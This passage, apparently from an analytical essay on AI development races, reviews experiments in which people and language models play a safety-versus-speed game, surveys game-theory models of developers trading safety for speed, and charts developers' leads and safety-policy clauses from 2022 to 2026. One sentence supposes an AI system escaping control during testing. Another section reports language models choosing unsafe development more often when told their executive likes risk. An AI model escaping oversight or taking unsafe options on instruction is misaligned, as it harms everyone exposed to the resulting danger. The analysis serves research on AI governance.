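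| Choices in the previous round | Change in the odds of an unsafe choice for each step of lead |
|---|---|
| Both safe | −26% |
| Only the rival unsafe | −7% |
| Only the player unsafe | +19% |
| Both unsafe | +23% |

In the two simpler models, being ahead is associated with slightly more unsafe play, but the association is not statistically significant. That falling behind drives unsafe development is therefore only one possible reading of the data, and it is fairly fragile.

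Position is hard to interpret here because it depends entirely on past choices. Both players take at least one step every round, so a player can get ahead only by choosing unsafe development more often than the rival. Reckless players therefore tend to be in front, and if falling behind makes people reckless, this would hide some of that effect. Giving some players a head start at random, much as Kassab and Xie assigned starting positions, would separate the effect of position from the player's own recklessness.

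The rules also give followers a reason to be unsafe besides catching up, because a loser can't suffer a setback. Suppose the race lasts nine rounds, the maximum risk is 90% and the rival always chooses unsafe development. A player who is always safe loses and earns 5.4 points. One who is always unsafe ties but faces a 90% chance of losing everything, so the expected payoff is 6.8 points. One who is unsafe in eight rounds and safe in one loses narrowly and earns 16.6. A player who expects to lose should therefore usually choose the unsafe option, which earns more points each round. An AI developer in second place would have no such protection if its own system caused an accident.

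Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how much competition itself adds to unsafe behaviour. The danger also fell only on the player who created it. In the AI race models that include a shared catastrophe, each player must consider the risk its rival creates as well as its own.

### Language models in the same race

A month later, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the same game, each against a copy of itself. They compared the first five rounds of 420 records of play, 60 from each model, with those of 340 people from the original experiment.

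| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

GPT-5.4-nano comes close to the human average, but similar averages can come from different ways of playing. Pham and colleagues sorted the records into eleven common patterns of play. People appeared in all eleven, whereas nearly all of the Claude models' games fell into two. Claude Opus 5 almost always chose unsafe development when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high. People, by contrast, had barely distinguished between a 60% risk and a 90% risk.

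The models also responded differently to being behind. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 20% of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead, and 33% when it was last. GPT-5.4-nano's rates were 84% and 87%, so its position made little difference.

When the researchers told GPT-5-nano that its company's executive was very willing to take risks, the pattern reversed, and the model chose unsafe development 63% of the time when leading and 50% when last. Pham and colleagues suspect that the reversal came from the game's rules rather than from any effect of being ahead, because unsafe choices move a player into the lead. That bias can't explain why the model was more reckless in last place without the instruction, so that result is somewhat better evidence that falling behind affected its choices.

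It is also unclear how well the seven models understood the race. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in detail only on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a smaller model that is not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out how a round changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. When they gave it a card showing the immediate consequences of each choice, its unsafe rate rose from 52% to 61%, though the margins of error overlap. The seven models may have understood the race much better, but we can't tell from their choices alone.

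Instructions affected the models' play far more than their competitive position did. For the models tested with a full range of instructions, describing the executive as very willing to take risks rather than very cautious raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. A company that let a language model make such decisions could therefore get very different behaviour in the same competitive position, depending on how it described the job. Among people, attitude to risk, measured before the game, had almost no correlation with unsafe play.

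## 2013 to mid-2026: models in which AI developers trade safety for speed once

In the patent-race models, a developer that hurries spends more money. In models of AI races, hurrying also leaves less time, or fewer people and chips, for safety work, and a disaster can hurt the loser and the rest of the world as well as the winner. Most of these AI models are simpler than the step races in one respect, because each developer chooses once between speed and safety and doesn't adjust as the race unfolds.

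### Capability minus safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report that appeared in a journal in 2016, was the starting point for these models. In it, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the AI, which works with probability equal to that team's *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

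Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score, so *μ* measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. Cutting corners rarely changes who wins when *μ* is 10, but it can make up for any lack of skill when *μ* is 0.5.

A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI works. Armstrong and colleagues call *e* enmity. At 0, the teams don't care who succeeds, and at 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Enmity corresponds to the prize in earlier models because it is how much more the winner gets than the loser. A team with no rivals would take full precautions, so all the danger in this model comes from competition.

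Suppose first that everyone knows everyone's capability, and the best team is ahead of the second by a gap *Δ*. If the leader's safety level is *s*, the second team can win only by going below *s* − *Δ*. Its AI would then work with a probability of just under *s* − *Δ*, whereas letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s* to it. The two are equal when *s* = *Δ*/*e*, so the leader chooses that safety level, because with a higher one the second team would gain by undercutting it. With an enmity *e* of 1 and a gap of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. If the gap is zero, each team undercuts the other until neither takes any precautions, even if enmity is low.

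Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know only their own capability, and teams that don't know even that. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when *μ* is 2:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
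| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Adding teams usually makes disaster more likely. In the first column, a small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. But the cut does harm only if that team wins, which is less likely in a crowded race, so each team has less reason to be careful. The effect can reverse when teams know only their own capability, because only weak teams then take risks, and the best of five teams is rarely weak. With *μ* at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3.0% to 1.3%.

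More surprisingly, teams in this model are always safest when they know nothing about anyone's capabilities, including their own, because they can't tell whether cutting corners would decide the race. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was close to that state, because organisations knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be. Developers that can measure their models' abilities every month presumably know more. Whether teams are safer knowing only their own capabilities or each other's as well depends on the model's parameters. With *μ* and enmity both at 0.5, two teams have a 67% chance of disaster if they know each other's capabilities and 78% if each knows only its own.

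### Adding luck to the contest

In that model the highest score always wins, however narrow the margin. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck play a part. They model two states, and the chance that the first one wins is:

*P* = e^(*mk*₁) / (e^(*mk*₁) + e^(*mk*₂))

As before, *k* is capability minus safety, and *m* is a parameter called decisiveness. When *m* is zero, each developer is equally likely to win the race. As *m* grows without limit, the model approaches the one by Armstrong and colleagues.

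If the two states are equally capable and know it, each chooses a safety level of 2 divided by *m* times enmity, or full safety if that comes to more than 1. With an enmity of 0.9, the chance of disaster is:

| Decisiveness | States level | One state ahead by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 5% |
| 6 | 63% | 46% |
| No luck at all | 100% | 44% |

A race between evenly matched states is more dangerous than an uneven one only when the contest is fairly decisive. When luck matters a lot, evenly matched states have no reason to cut corners, but a state that is behind still has some reason to.

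One objection to this whole approach is that sensible governments or companies are unlikely to cut safety to almost nothing, because a developer gains little by winning with a system that will probably fail. Emery-Xu and colleagues' model partly supports this objection. With an enmity of 0.9, level rivals keep full precautions unless abandoning them entirely would raise a state's chance of winning from 50% to more than about 90%. And at a decisiveness of 6, they stop cutting at a safety level of 0.37, which still leaves a 63% chance of disaster. A race can therefore be extremely dangerous even when safety stays well above zero.

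States that learn about a rival's capabilities may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut corners to win. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the second effect is stronger only when the race is very decisive, meaning that a small lead reliably wins. In their illustration, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge above a decisiveness of 6, and safer below it. So whether publishing capability results makes a race safer depends on how decisive the race is, which is very hard to measure for AI.

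In another version of the model, the loser's work can also cause a disaster, for instance because both sides run risky tests. Each side is then only partly responsible for the overall risk. If the two contribute equally to the risk and don't know their capabilities, an enmity of 0.9 reduces the safety they choose by up to 45% compared with when only the winner's work can cause a disaster.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with four episodes, one for each combination of a small or large gap and public or private information. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about missile production without offering proof. The United States believed it was far behind and built missiles quickly, then found by 1961 that it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. When the Soviet Union publicly launched the Sputnik satellite, the Americans knew the gap was small and launched their own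 satellite four months later. Both episodes fit the model, but they mostly show states hurrying rather than giving up safety. The four cases are also a weak test because the modellers chose them.

### A prisoner's dilemma or a coordination game

*Racing to the Precipice* lets developers choose their level of safety from a continuous range. Much of the public argument considers only two options, racing or holding back, and treats the choice as a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever its rival does, yet both would be better off if neither raced. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) worked out when this description is right.

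Two countries each choose a baseline or an accelerated pace, without seeing the other's choice. One will develop AGI first and get a benefit *A*, while the other gets a smaller benefit, *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first, but a country that holds back while the other accelerates has a smaller chance, *x*. If either accelerates, both lose *c* because of the added danger.

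Accelerating against a rival that holds back raises a country's expected reward by (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). The game is a prisoner's dilemma if this gain is more than *c*, and a coordination game, in which each country prefers to do whatever the other does, if it is less. Suppose being first is worth 100, being second is worth 20, and a country that holds back alone has a 25% chance of being first. The gain from accelerating is then 0.25 × 80 = 20.

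| | Cost of danger 10 | Cost of danger 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 60 each | 60 each |
| One accelerates | 70 for it, 30 for the other | 50 for it, 10 for the other |
| Both accelerate | 50 each | 30 each |

In the left column, each country does better by accelerating whatever its rival does, so both end up with 50 instead of 60. In the right column, each country does better by doing what it expects its rival to do. If the rival holds back, holding back yields 60 rather than 50, and if the rival accelerates, accelerating yields 30 rather than 10. Greater danger therefore makes mutual restraint stable, but mutual racing remains stable too. Abraham and colleagues conclude that the countries would need ways to verify each other's actions, so that each could trust the other to hold back.

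They also let the game last until AGI arrives at some unpredictable time, with the countries earning money in the meantime. If each country sticks to one pace throughout, holding back is stable when:

((1 − *p*)/*p*) × ((0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*) < *C* − *F*

Here *p* is the chance that AGI doesn't arrive in a given round, *C* is what a country earns in a round when both hold back, and *F* is what it earns by accelerating alone. With a cost of danger of 10 and a *p* of 90%, a country has to earn at least 1.1 more per round when both hold back than when it accelerates alone. AI companies would find this condition hard to meet, because they probably earn more in the short run by releasing better models sooner.

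*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, disputes the usual answer to students who ask why anyone is still building such dangerous technology, which is that AGI is an arms race. The essay quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who in 2024 called hopes for an international safety treaty "fanciful". In Abraham and colleagues' terms, pessimism about treaties is well founded in the left column, where each side would gain by breaking the agreement. It is partly self-fulfilling in the right column, where a country races only because it expects the other to.

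### When shared ruin drops out of the decision

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, by the economist David Tan, reaches a much bleaker conclusion about the same danger. The first of two players to deploy AGI gets its value *V* with probability *π*, the chance that it is safe, and pays a cost *I*. With probability 1 − *π*, both players lose *D*. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

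First to deploy: *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

Beaten by the rival: −(1 − *π*)*D*

The disaster term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares them. Being first is better whenever *V* exceeds *I*/*π*, no matter how large *D* is. Deploying is worth it in absolute terms, though, only when *V* exceeds (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/*π*. Tan calls the range between these thresholds the "suicide region". Taking the two players' interests together, the threshold is higher still, because the disaster hits both. With an 80% chance of safety and a deployment cost of 10:

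| Disaster cost to each player | Being first beats being second above | Deploying beats nothing above | Deploying is best for the pair above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 62.5 |
| 1,000 | 12.5 | 262.5 | 512.5 |

A worse disaster widens the suicide region but doesn't make any developer wait longer. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a country that doesn't strike first can expect to survive. The harm from a war then counts only against striking, so it deters a first strike.

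The argument depends on what a player expects its rival to do. Suppose the AGI is worth 30 and the disaster cost is 100. A player gets −6 by deploying first and −20 if it is beaten, but both players get zero if neither deploys. A player that is sure its rival will wait should wait too, which is the coordination game again. Tan takes the rival's acceleration as given, on the grounds that the race is already under way.

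That assumption would be easier to defend if the value of AGI rose over time. When the value reaches 37.5, deploying breaks even, and each player would rather deploy slightly earlier at a small loss than risk the other deploying first and leaving it with −20. The same reasoning then applies to that earlier moment, and so on back to 12.5, where deploying first and being beaten are equally bad. Only a way to prevent later deployment would stop this.

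If a player thinks its own system is safer than its rival's, the disaster doesn't cancel out of its decision and instead makes it hurry. Suppose the player puts its own chance of safety at 80% and its rival's at 70%. A disaster cost of 100 then adds 10 to the advantage of going first. That equals the cost of deployment, so the player would be no worse off deploying a worthless system than letting the rival go first. If two developers each think their own system is safer by this much, both will hurry, even though at least one of them is wrong.

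Tan suggests two remedies. The first is to share the prize. In the example with a disaster cost of 100, giving the loser 40% of the prize would delay deployment to the time that is best for the two developers together. The second is to make developers post collateral, which they forfeit if they deploy without a safety certificate. The collateral would have to be twice the disaster cost to have the same effect, which Tan accepts is impossible if the disaster is global ruin. Smaller sums would still help, at least against survivable accidents.

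### Whether more developers make it worse

The number of players does not affect the cancellation in Tan's model, but it matters a great deal in other models, and the direction of its effect differs between them.

In Polborn's *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), each player chooses how loosely to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful, but beyond some unknown point they cause a catastrophe for everyone. Only the loosest player's choice affects the risk. A stricter player therefore gives up some chance of winning without making anyone safer, so in any equilibrium where players don't randomise, they all choose the same level.

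The player that most wants to win determines which levels can last. Polborn recounts that Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, would have stopped if the chance of igniting the atmosphere had exceeded about three in a million. In this model, a player with such a strict limit would still end up matching a less scrupulous rival.

Let *N* be the number of players and *w* the value of winning to the keenest one, where losing is worth 0 and a catastrophe −1. Let *α* measure how much extra power improves the chance of winning. A level can last only if loosening it by 1% would lower the chance of survival by at least this percentage:

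*α*(*N* − 1)*w* / (*N*(*N* + *w*))

A higher figure means more pressure to loosen safety. With *α* at 1 and *w* at 0.1, the figure is 0.024 for two players, 0.016 for five and 0.009 for ten. The pressure is greatest with two players here because a little more power is less likely to change who wins in a larger field. If *w* is 10, the figure rises from 0.42 for two players to 0.54 for four, then falls. In the formula, the pattern changes at a *w* of 1, where the gap between winning and losing equals the gap between losing and catastrophe.

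*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous. Firms expect to gain from achieving AGI if there are fewer than a critical number of them, but beyond that number they keep racing even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off.

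In a simplified example, the winner gains 100, every lab loses 100 if there is a disaster, and each lab has an equal share of the resources. A lab's chance of winning is its share of total spending on speed, and the chance that its system causes a disaster is the fraction of its own resources it spends on speed.

| Number of labs | Resources spent on speed | Chance of disaster | Expected payoff to each lab |
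|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 20% | 20 |
| 3 | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| 4 | 27% | 27% | −9 |
| 10 | 31% | 31% | −24 |

The critical number here is three. With four labs, each expects to lose 9 but stays in the race, because a lab that dropped out would still face a 25% chance of disaster from the other three, an expected loss of 25. In an account of the research from UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda likewise says that firms keep racing because a catastrophe would affect them whether or not they took part.

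The example also shows why a firm might want to limit its own spending on speed. If one of two labs could bind itself to spending 10% on speed instead of 20%, the other's best reply would be about 15%. The chance of disaster would fall from 20% to 13%, and the payoffs would rise from 20 each to 22 for the lab that committed and 38 for its rival. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that such commitments can leave all firms better off, and suggest this is one reason AI companies might sincerely ask for regulation while investing billions.

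In their model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the risk of disaster reverses at the critical number of firms. UChicago Harris reports that extra resources may improve safety when there are few firms. Limiting computing power could therefore reduce safety in a concentrated industry.

Polborn worked on both papers, which seem to reach opposite results on the number of competitors because they differ in whose carelessness does harm. In the later paper's example with labs, as in *Racing to the Precipice*, a developer's carelessness does harm only if that developer wins. Extra rivals make winning less likely, so they weaken the reason to be careful. In Polborn's 2025 model, a careless player can destroy everyone without winning, so extra rivals reduce the expected benefit of taking risks but not all of the expected harm. An AI system that escaped control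 during testing would fit the 2025 model better, while one that became dangerous only after overtaking every other system would fit the later model better. Gan, who published an estimate for AI labs in November 2026, regards underinvestment in safety under competition as a familiar mechanism and focuses on estimating its size.

### What divides the two sides

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, accept that the case for racing has the form of a prisoner's dilemma but deny that the real situation is one. They argue that racing increases several kinds of risk and makes opponents more likely to race, and that its advocates may overrate its benefits. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, likewise argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

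A small change to Abraham and colleagues' game shows where the disagreement lies. In their version, both countries pay the full cost of danger as soon as one accelerates, even if the careful country gets there first. Once the rival is racing, joining in therefore adds no danger at all. Tan's model has the same feature. Suppose instead that the danger comes only from the winner's system, and only if the winner accelerated. With the earlier numbers, the best choice becomes:

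| Expected cost if the winner accelerated | If the rival holds back | If the rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Below 27 | Accelerate | Accelerate |
| 27 to 80 | Hold back | Accelerate |
| Above 80 | Hold back | Hold back |

The bottom row is new. If the danger is great enough, a country does better to hold back even when its rival races, because it still has a 25% chance of finishing first with a safe system, and that is worth more than better odds of winning with a dangerous one.

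In this example the bottom row begins where the expected loss from ruin equals the difference in value between first and second place, so the value of second place matters as much as the danger. If losing to the rival would be about as bad as ruin, racing makes sense unless ruin is nearly certain. A modest chance of ruin justifies holding back if second place is tolerable. Someone who expects a 10% chance of ruin, and for whom ruin is ten times as bad as coming second instead of first, should be roughly indifferent between racing and holding back.

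People who favour racing therefore usually need to believe that coming second would itself be a catastrophe, or that their own haste adds little to a danger that already exists. Arbel and Tokson doubt that a lead would last, which counts against the first belief. The second is more plausible for a small developer than for one of the two or three leading developers.

### One choice, and a gap that never changes

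These games cannot represent Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's point that racing makes opponents race. The players choose simultaneously or take the other's choice as given, so neither can provoke or reassure the other by its actions. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, firms can influence each other by committing first, but they don't then observe the race and reconsider.

For the same reason, the models can't show how effort changes as the gap changes. Emery-Xu and colleagues compare pairs of states that are level with pairs that are far apart, but each pair's gap is fixed from the start. Abraham and colleagues' longer game is a memoryless race, so it has no leader or follower. To show whether a developer would slow down after pulling away, or stop because its rival had stopped, a model has to let the developer choose more than once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) does this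 by having two firms set their speed at every date.

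## 2022 to 2026: how AI developers responded to one another

Real developers repeatedly choose how fast to work, partly by watching one another. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, they have left a public record of releases, delays, staff transfers and appeals to slow down. The record shows what developers released much better than how much effort they put in, so it is much more useful for testing some predictions of the race models than others.

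### Who led, and by how much

Google should have started years ahead, because it had developed the technology behind large language models, as Siegler (2026) points out in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* If a small lead were enough to make rivals give up, OpenAI would have had little reason to compete. But the preemption models assume that a leader speeds up as soon as a rival challenges it, and Google was slow to use its lead.

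The research group Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 on it, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. OpenAI's GPT-4 held first place for about a year from March 2023. Since February 2024 the top model has changed 17 times, and the median time in first place has been about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

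In eight of those 17 cases, OpenAI replaced its own model, so the lead passed from one company to another nine times. Between the end of February 2024 and mid-August 2026, OpenAI led about 75% of the time, Anthropic 21% and Google 4%.

In the two-step race worked through earlier, the leader had a 65% chance of making the next advance. OpenAI set the next record at a similar rate when it was in front, 8 times out of 13, and it set the next record all four times that another company was in front. Four cases are very few, but they suggest that OpenAI set so many records because it was a strong developer that released often, not because being ahead helped it.

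Since September 2024 the best score has risen by about 14 points a year, so 1.2 points is worth roughly a month. Converting the scores this way gives each developer's distance behind the best public model:

| Developer | Mid-August 2025 | End of February 2026 | Mid-August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | leader | leader | 0.7 months |
| Anthropic | 4.8 months | 1.1 months | leader |
| Google | 3.6 months | 1.4 months | 4.6 months |
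| xAI (Elon Musk's company) | 2.6 months | 3.5 months | 5.4 months |
| Alibaba (China) | 4.5 months | 7.7 months | 5.2 months |
| Moonshot (China) | 8.1 months | 6.9 months | 4.4 months |
| DeepSeek (China) | 6.9 months | 8.4 months | 6.3 months |
| Meta | 14.5 months | 19.9 months | 6.3 months |

Leads did not grow between August 2025 and August 2026. Excluding Meta, the average follower went from 5.1 months behind to 4.4, and the company in front at the end had been fifth at the start. This counts against increasing dominance as a description of the industry so far, and against the idea that a small lead decides the race. Models with leapfrogging fit the evidence better.

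Meta does not fit the step race well. It was almost 20 months behind in February, and in the step race a follower that far behind barely tries, yet Meta released a much better model in April. Microsoft and Amazon have behaved more like discouraged followers. Siegler reports that their chief executives have said they are comfortable with others leading. But both companies own large stakes in Anthropic and OpenAI, so they profit when those two succeed, and earlier examples showed that a developer hurries less when it still does well after losing.

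The rankings are less exact than they look in the table. Epoch AI's 90% range for Claude Fable 5, the leader in August 2026, runs from 159 to 166, so Anthropic and OpenAI were effectively level. The lead passed from one company to another nine times, but only once by more than three points, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024. Some of the other changes may be noise. Epoch AI also warns that developers can tune a model to do well on particular tests.

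Other measures rank the developers differently. In March 2026 OpenAI was first on Epoch AI's index but fourth on Arena, where people compare two models' answers and vote, according to Stanford HAI (2026). Anthropic was first on Arena, 22 rating points ahead of OpenAI. With that lead, voters would be expected to prefer Anthropic's answer to OpenAI's about 53% of the time, a difference that a customer might not notice.

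For open models, Epoch AI likewise found an average lag of four months from January 2026, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that the lag had widened slightly since October 2025. The average gap was eight points, or about seven months at the usual rate of progress. The four- and seven-month figures presumably differ because the best score rises in jumps, so an open model can match a closed model from four months ago and still score well below the newest one.

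All these measures date a model from its public release, so they can miss a lead held by an unreleased model. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, wrote in October that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably gave up a large part of a lead of several months. Fable 5, released in June, was the first public model of that class. If the February model was already as capable as Fable 5, Anthropic was about five months ahead of the best public model at a time when the table shows it a month behind. The step race assumes that rivals can see each other's progress, but in this case they may have been badly wrong about who was ahead.

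The lead changed repeatedly in the autumn. In June, the independent testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) had put Anthropic nearly five points ahead of every other developer on its index. By September, after revising the index, it reported a tie between Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon then took the lead and lost it in November to Claude Fable 5.2, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

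### AI that speeds up its maker's research

Recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, could make developers' leads over their rivals start to grow. According to Semafor, Anthropic said in June that Claude was writing 80% of the company's code. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because of recursive self-improvement.

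Google DeepMind has given two rather different accounts of whether AI is speeding up its own AI development. In one, from October 2026, it reported no significant speed-up, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Scores on its internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate, and the company attributed one Gemini 4 model's unusually good score to more computing power and investment in the organisation.

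At the end of November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that self-improvement was driving the recent leap in the company's models, according to Mathur (2026), in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*. unwire.hk's *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督* (2026) notes that he gave no figure for the size of the effect. He also attributed much of the improvement to investments made six or seven months earlier and denied any sudden change, according to Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad*.

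The two accounts may be compatible if the effect is real but modest, or if it grew quickly in the autumn. The October report is better evidence of the effect's size because it is based on measurements. Kavukcuoglu also had a reason to sound confident, since a few weeks earlier Google's parent company, Alphabet, had lost half a trillion dollars in market value in a day over fears about AI spending.

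The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, took the opposite view from Google's October report. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026 sharply shortened the group's forecasts, mainly because the group estimated that AI was already speeding up research at one company. Google's measurements cover a different company, so they don't contradict that estimate. If both are right, the gap between the two companies should widen.

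Public models' scores had not begun rising faster by mid-August. The best public model then scored 162.5, two points below the trend since 2024 but within the normal scatter. These scores can't refute Amodei, because the data stop just as the acceleration he describes begins and because companies were holding models back.

Even a substantial advantage would take time to show. If the leader's own AI made its research 20% faster than its rival's, and the rival gained 14 points a year, the lead would grow by 2.8 points a year, which is less than the uncertainty on a single model's score. The record so far can't be used to tell whether self-improvement makes leads grow. It shows only that other forces were strong enough to keep leads small until the summer of 2026.

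### How followers catch up

One such force is the information that a release gives competitors, as with OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, beat OpenAI's first two reasoning models on Epoch AI's index and scored almost seven points more than the non-reasoning model DeepSeek had released less than four weeks earlier. Such a large, quick gain would be surprising if DeepSeek had only kept working steadily on the old approach. It fits the race models in which followers learn from a leader's success which approach to try.

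A follower can also train its model on a better model's answers, which engineers call distillation. Amodei wants measures against unauthorised distillation and stronger protection against the theft of models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. His request suggests Anthropic thinks copying harms it, but doesn't show how much of any rival's progress came from copying.

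Employees also take knowledge with them when they change companies. Former OpenAI staff founded Thinking Machines in early 2025, and in July 2026 the company released a model that scored about the same as GPT-5, eleven months after GPT-5 came out. Published research and cheaper computing would have helped any newcomer, so it is hard to tell how much the founders' prior knowledge contributed. All three channels work like the leak in the two-step race model. They let followers draw level without working harder, so a shrinking gap alone doesn't establish catch-up behaviour.

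### Responses and coincidences

The best-documented response to a rival's release came at the end of 2025. Google's Gemini 3 Pro took first place on 18 November. *How GPT-5.2 stacks up against Gemini 3.0 and Claude Opus 4.5* (Buntz, 2025) recounts a Bloomberg report that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declared an internal "code red" and fast-tracked a model codenamed Garlic. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, regaining first place 23 days after Gemini 3 Pro had taken it.

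OpenAI could not have built the model in that time, since, as *AI Roundup 148* points out, such models take months to train. It also reports that Fidji Simo, who runs OpenAI's applications business, called the extra resources "helpful". OpenAI therefore seems to have added people to a project that was already well under way and changed its release date. Neither account mentions shorter safety testing.

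In the step race model, a firm that falls behind reduces its effort. OpenAI increased its effort when it fell behind, although the gap was only about two and a half months. Participants in laboratory experiments also kept competing when they were slightly behind, so this episode fits the experiments better than the theory. It also suggests that a developer can speed up a release much faster than it can speed up research, a distinction the models don't make.

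Google may be an example of a follower that tried harder when it was further behind. It was about six months behind on Epoch AI's index when it made the investments that Kavukcuoglu credits, in about April or May 2026. In July Alphabet raised its planned capital spending for the year from $190 billion to around $205 billion, and by November Google had returned to first place. But the largest cloud companies have all been spending more, and they quadrupled their capital spending after GPT-4's release, according to Epoch AI. Google might well have raised its spending even if it had been ahead.

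There is less evidence that competition reduced caution. A Bloomberg Businessweek profile, excerpted by Readwise, describes a safety concern that arose at Anthropic days before it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. The company was rushing to keep up with rivals and was about to close a multibillion-dollar investment round. The profile documents this pressure, which does not by itself show that Anthropic skipped a test.

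Most claims that a developer released a model in response to a rival are based only on the release dates. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* calls Fable 5.2 a "resounding response" to Google's Gemini 4 models because it came soon afterwards. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, which would have been reason enough to release a model that month. In February 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic released major models on the same day.

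Chance can produce such coincidences when releases are this frequent. Epoch AI's table lists 26 releases by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta between January and mid-August 2026, counting models a company released on the same day as one release. All but one of these had later days to examine. If the companies' release dates were unrelated, another of the five would have followed within a week in about 12 of those 25 cases, and one did in 10. Including same-day releases changes the result little. The release dates are therefore not evidence that companies generally answered each other within days, although a few individual releases may have been answers.

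In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) defends Anthropic's "race to the top", in which a company that leads on safety pushes its rivals to match it, partly because they compete for the same recruits. He concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that this amounts to running two races at once, and that it is a bad bargain if the safety standard at the "top" is still far too low. He adds that, by Amodei's own account, a company can also raise its rivals' standards from second place. The models mostly don't allow a developer to raise a rival's standards by example.

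### Safety rules that depend on rivals

Developers have also taken their rivals' behaviour into account in their safety rules. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets the company relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it won't meaningfully add to the overall risk. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025 allowed the company to decide whether to adopt protections based on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

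Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of October 2024 allowed the company to use weaker safeguards if a rival was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent protection, because Anthropic's own addition to the risk would then be small. Under a February 2026 revision, Anthropic would delay development if it judged both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Companies revise these documents often, so each provision may apply only to the version cited.

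The 2024 clause uses the same assumption as Abraham and colleagues' game, in which joining a race that has already begun adds no danger. The 2026 clause is closer to the idea that a leader has room to slow down, but it also requires the company to make a judgment that could be very hard in practice. Anthropic was second on the public scores of February 2026, but it may have been first by months if the model it was holding back is counted.

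Clauses like these support the assumption that developers' choices about safety depend on one another. If every company had such a clause, a single careless developer could in principle lead all the others to lower their standards, much as in Polborn's 2025 model. The clauses permit a company to respond in this way, but they aren't evidence that any company has done so.

### The attempt to slow down together

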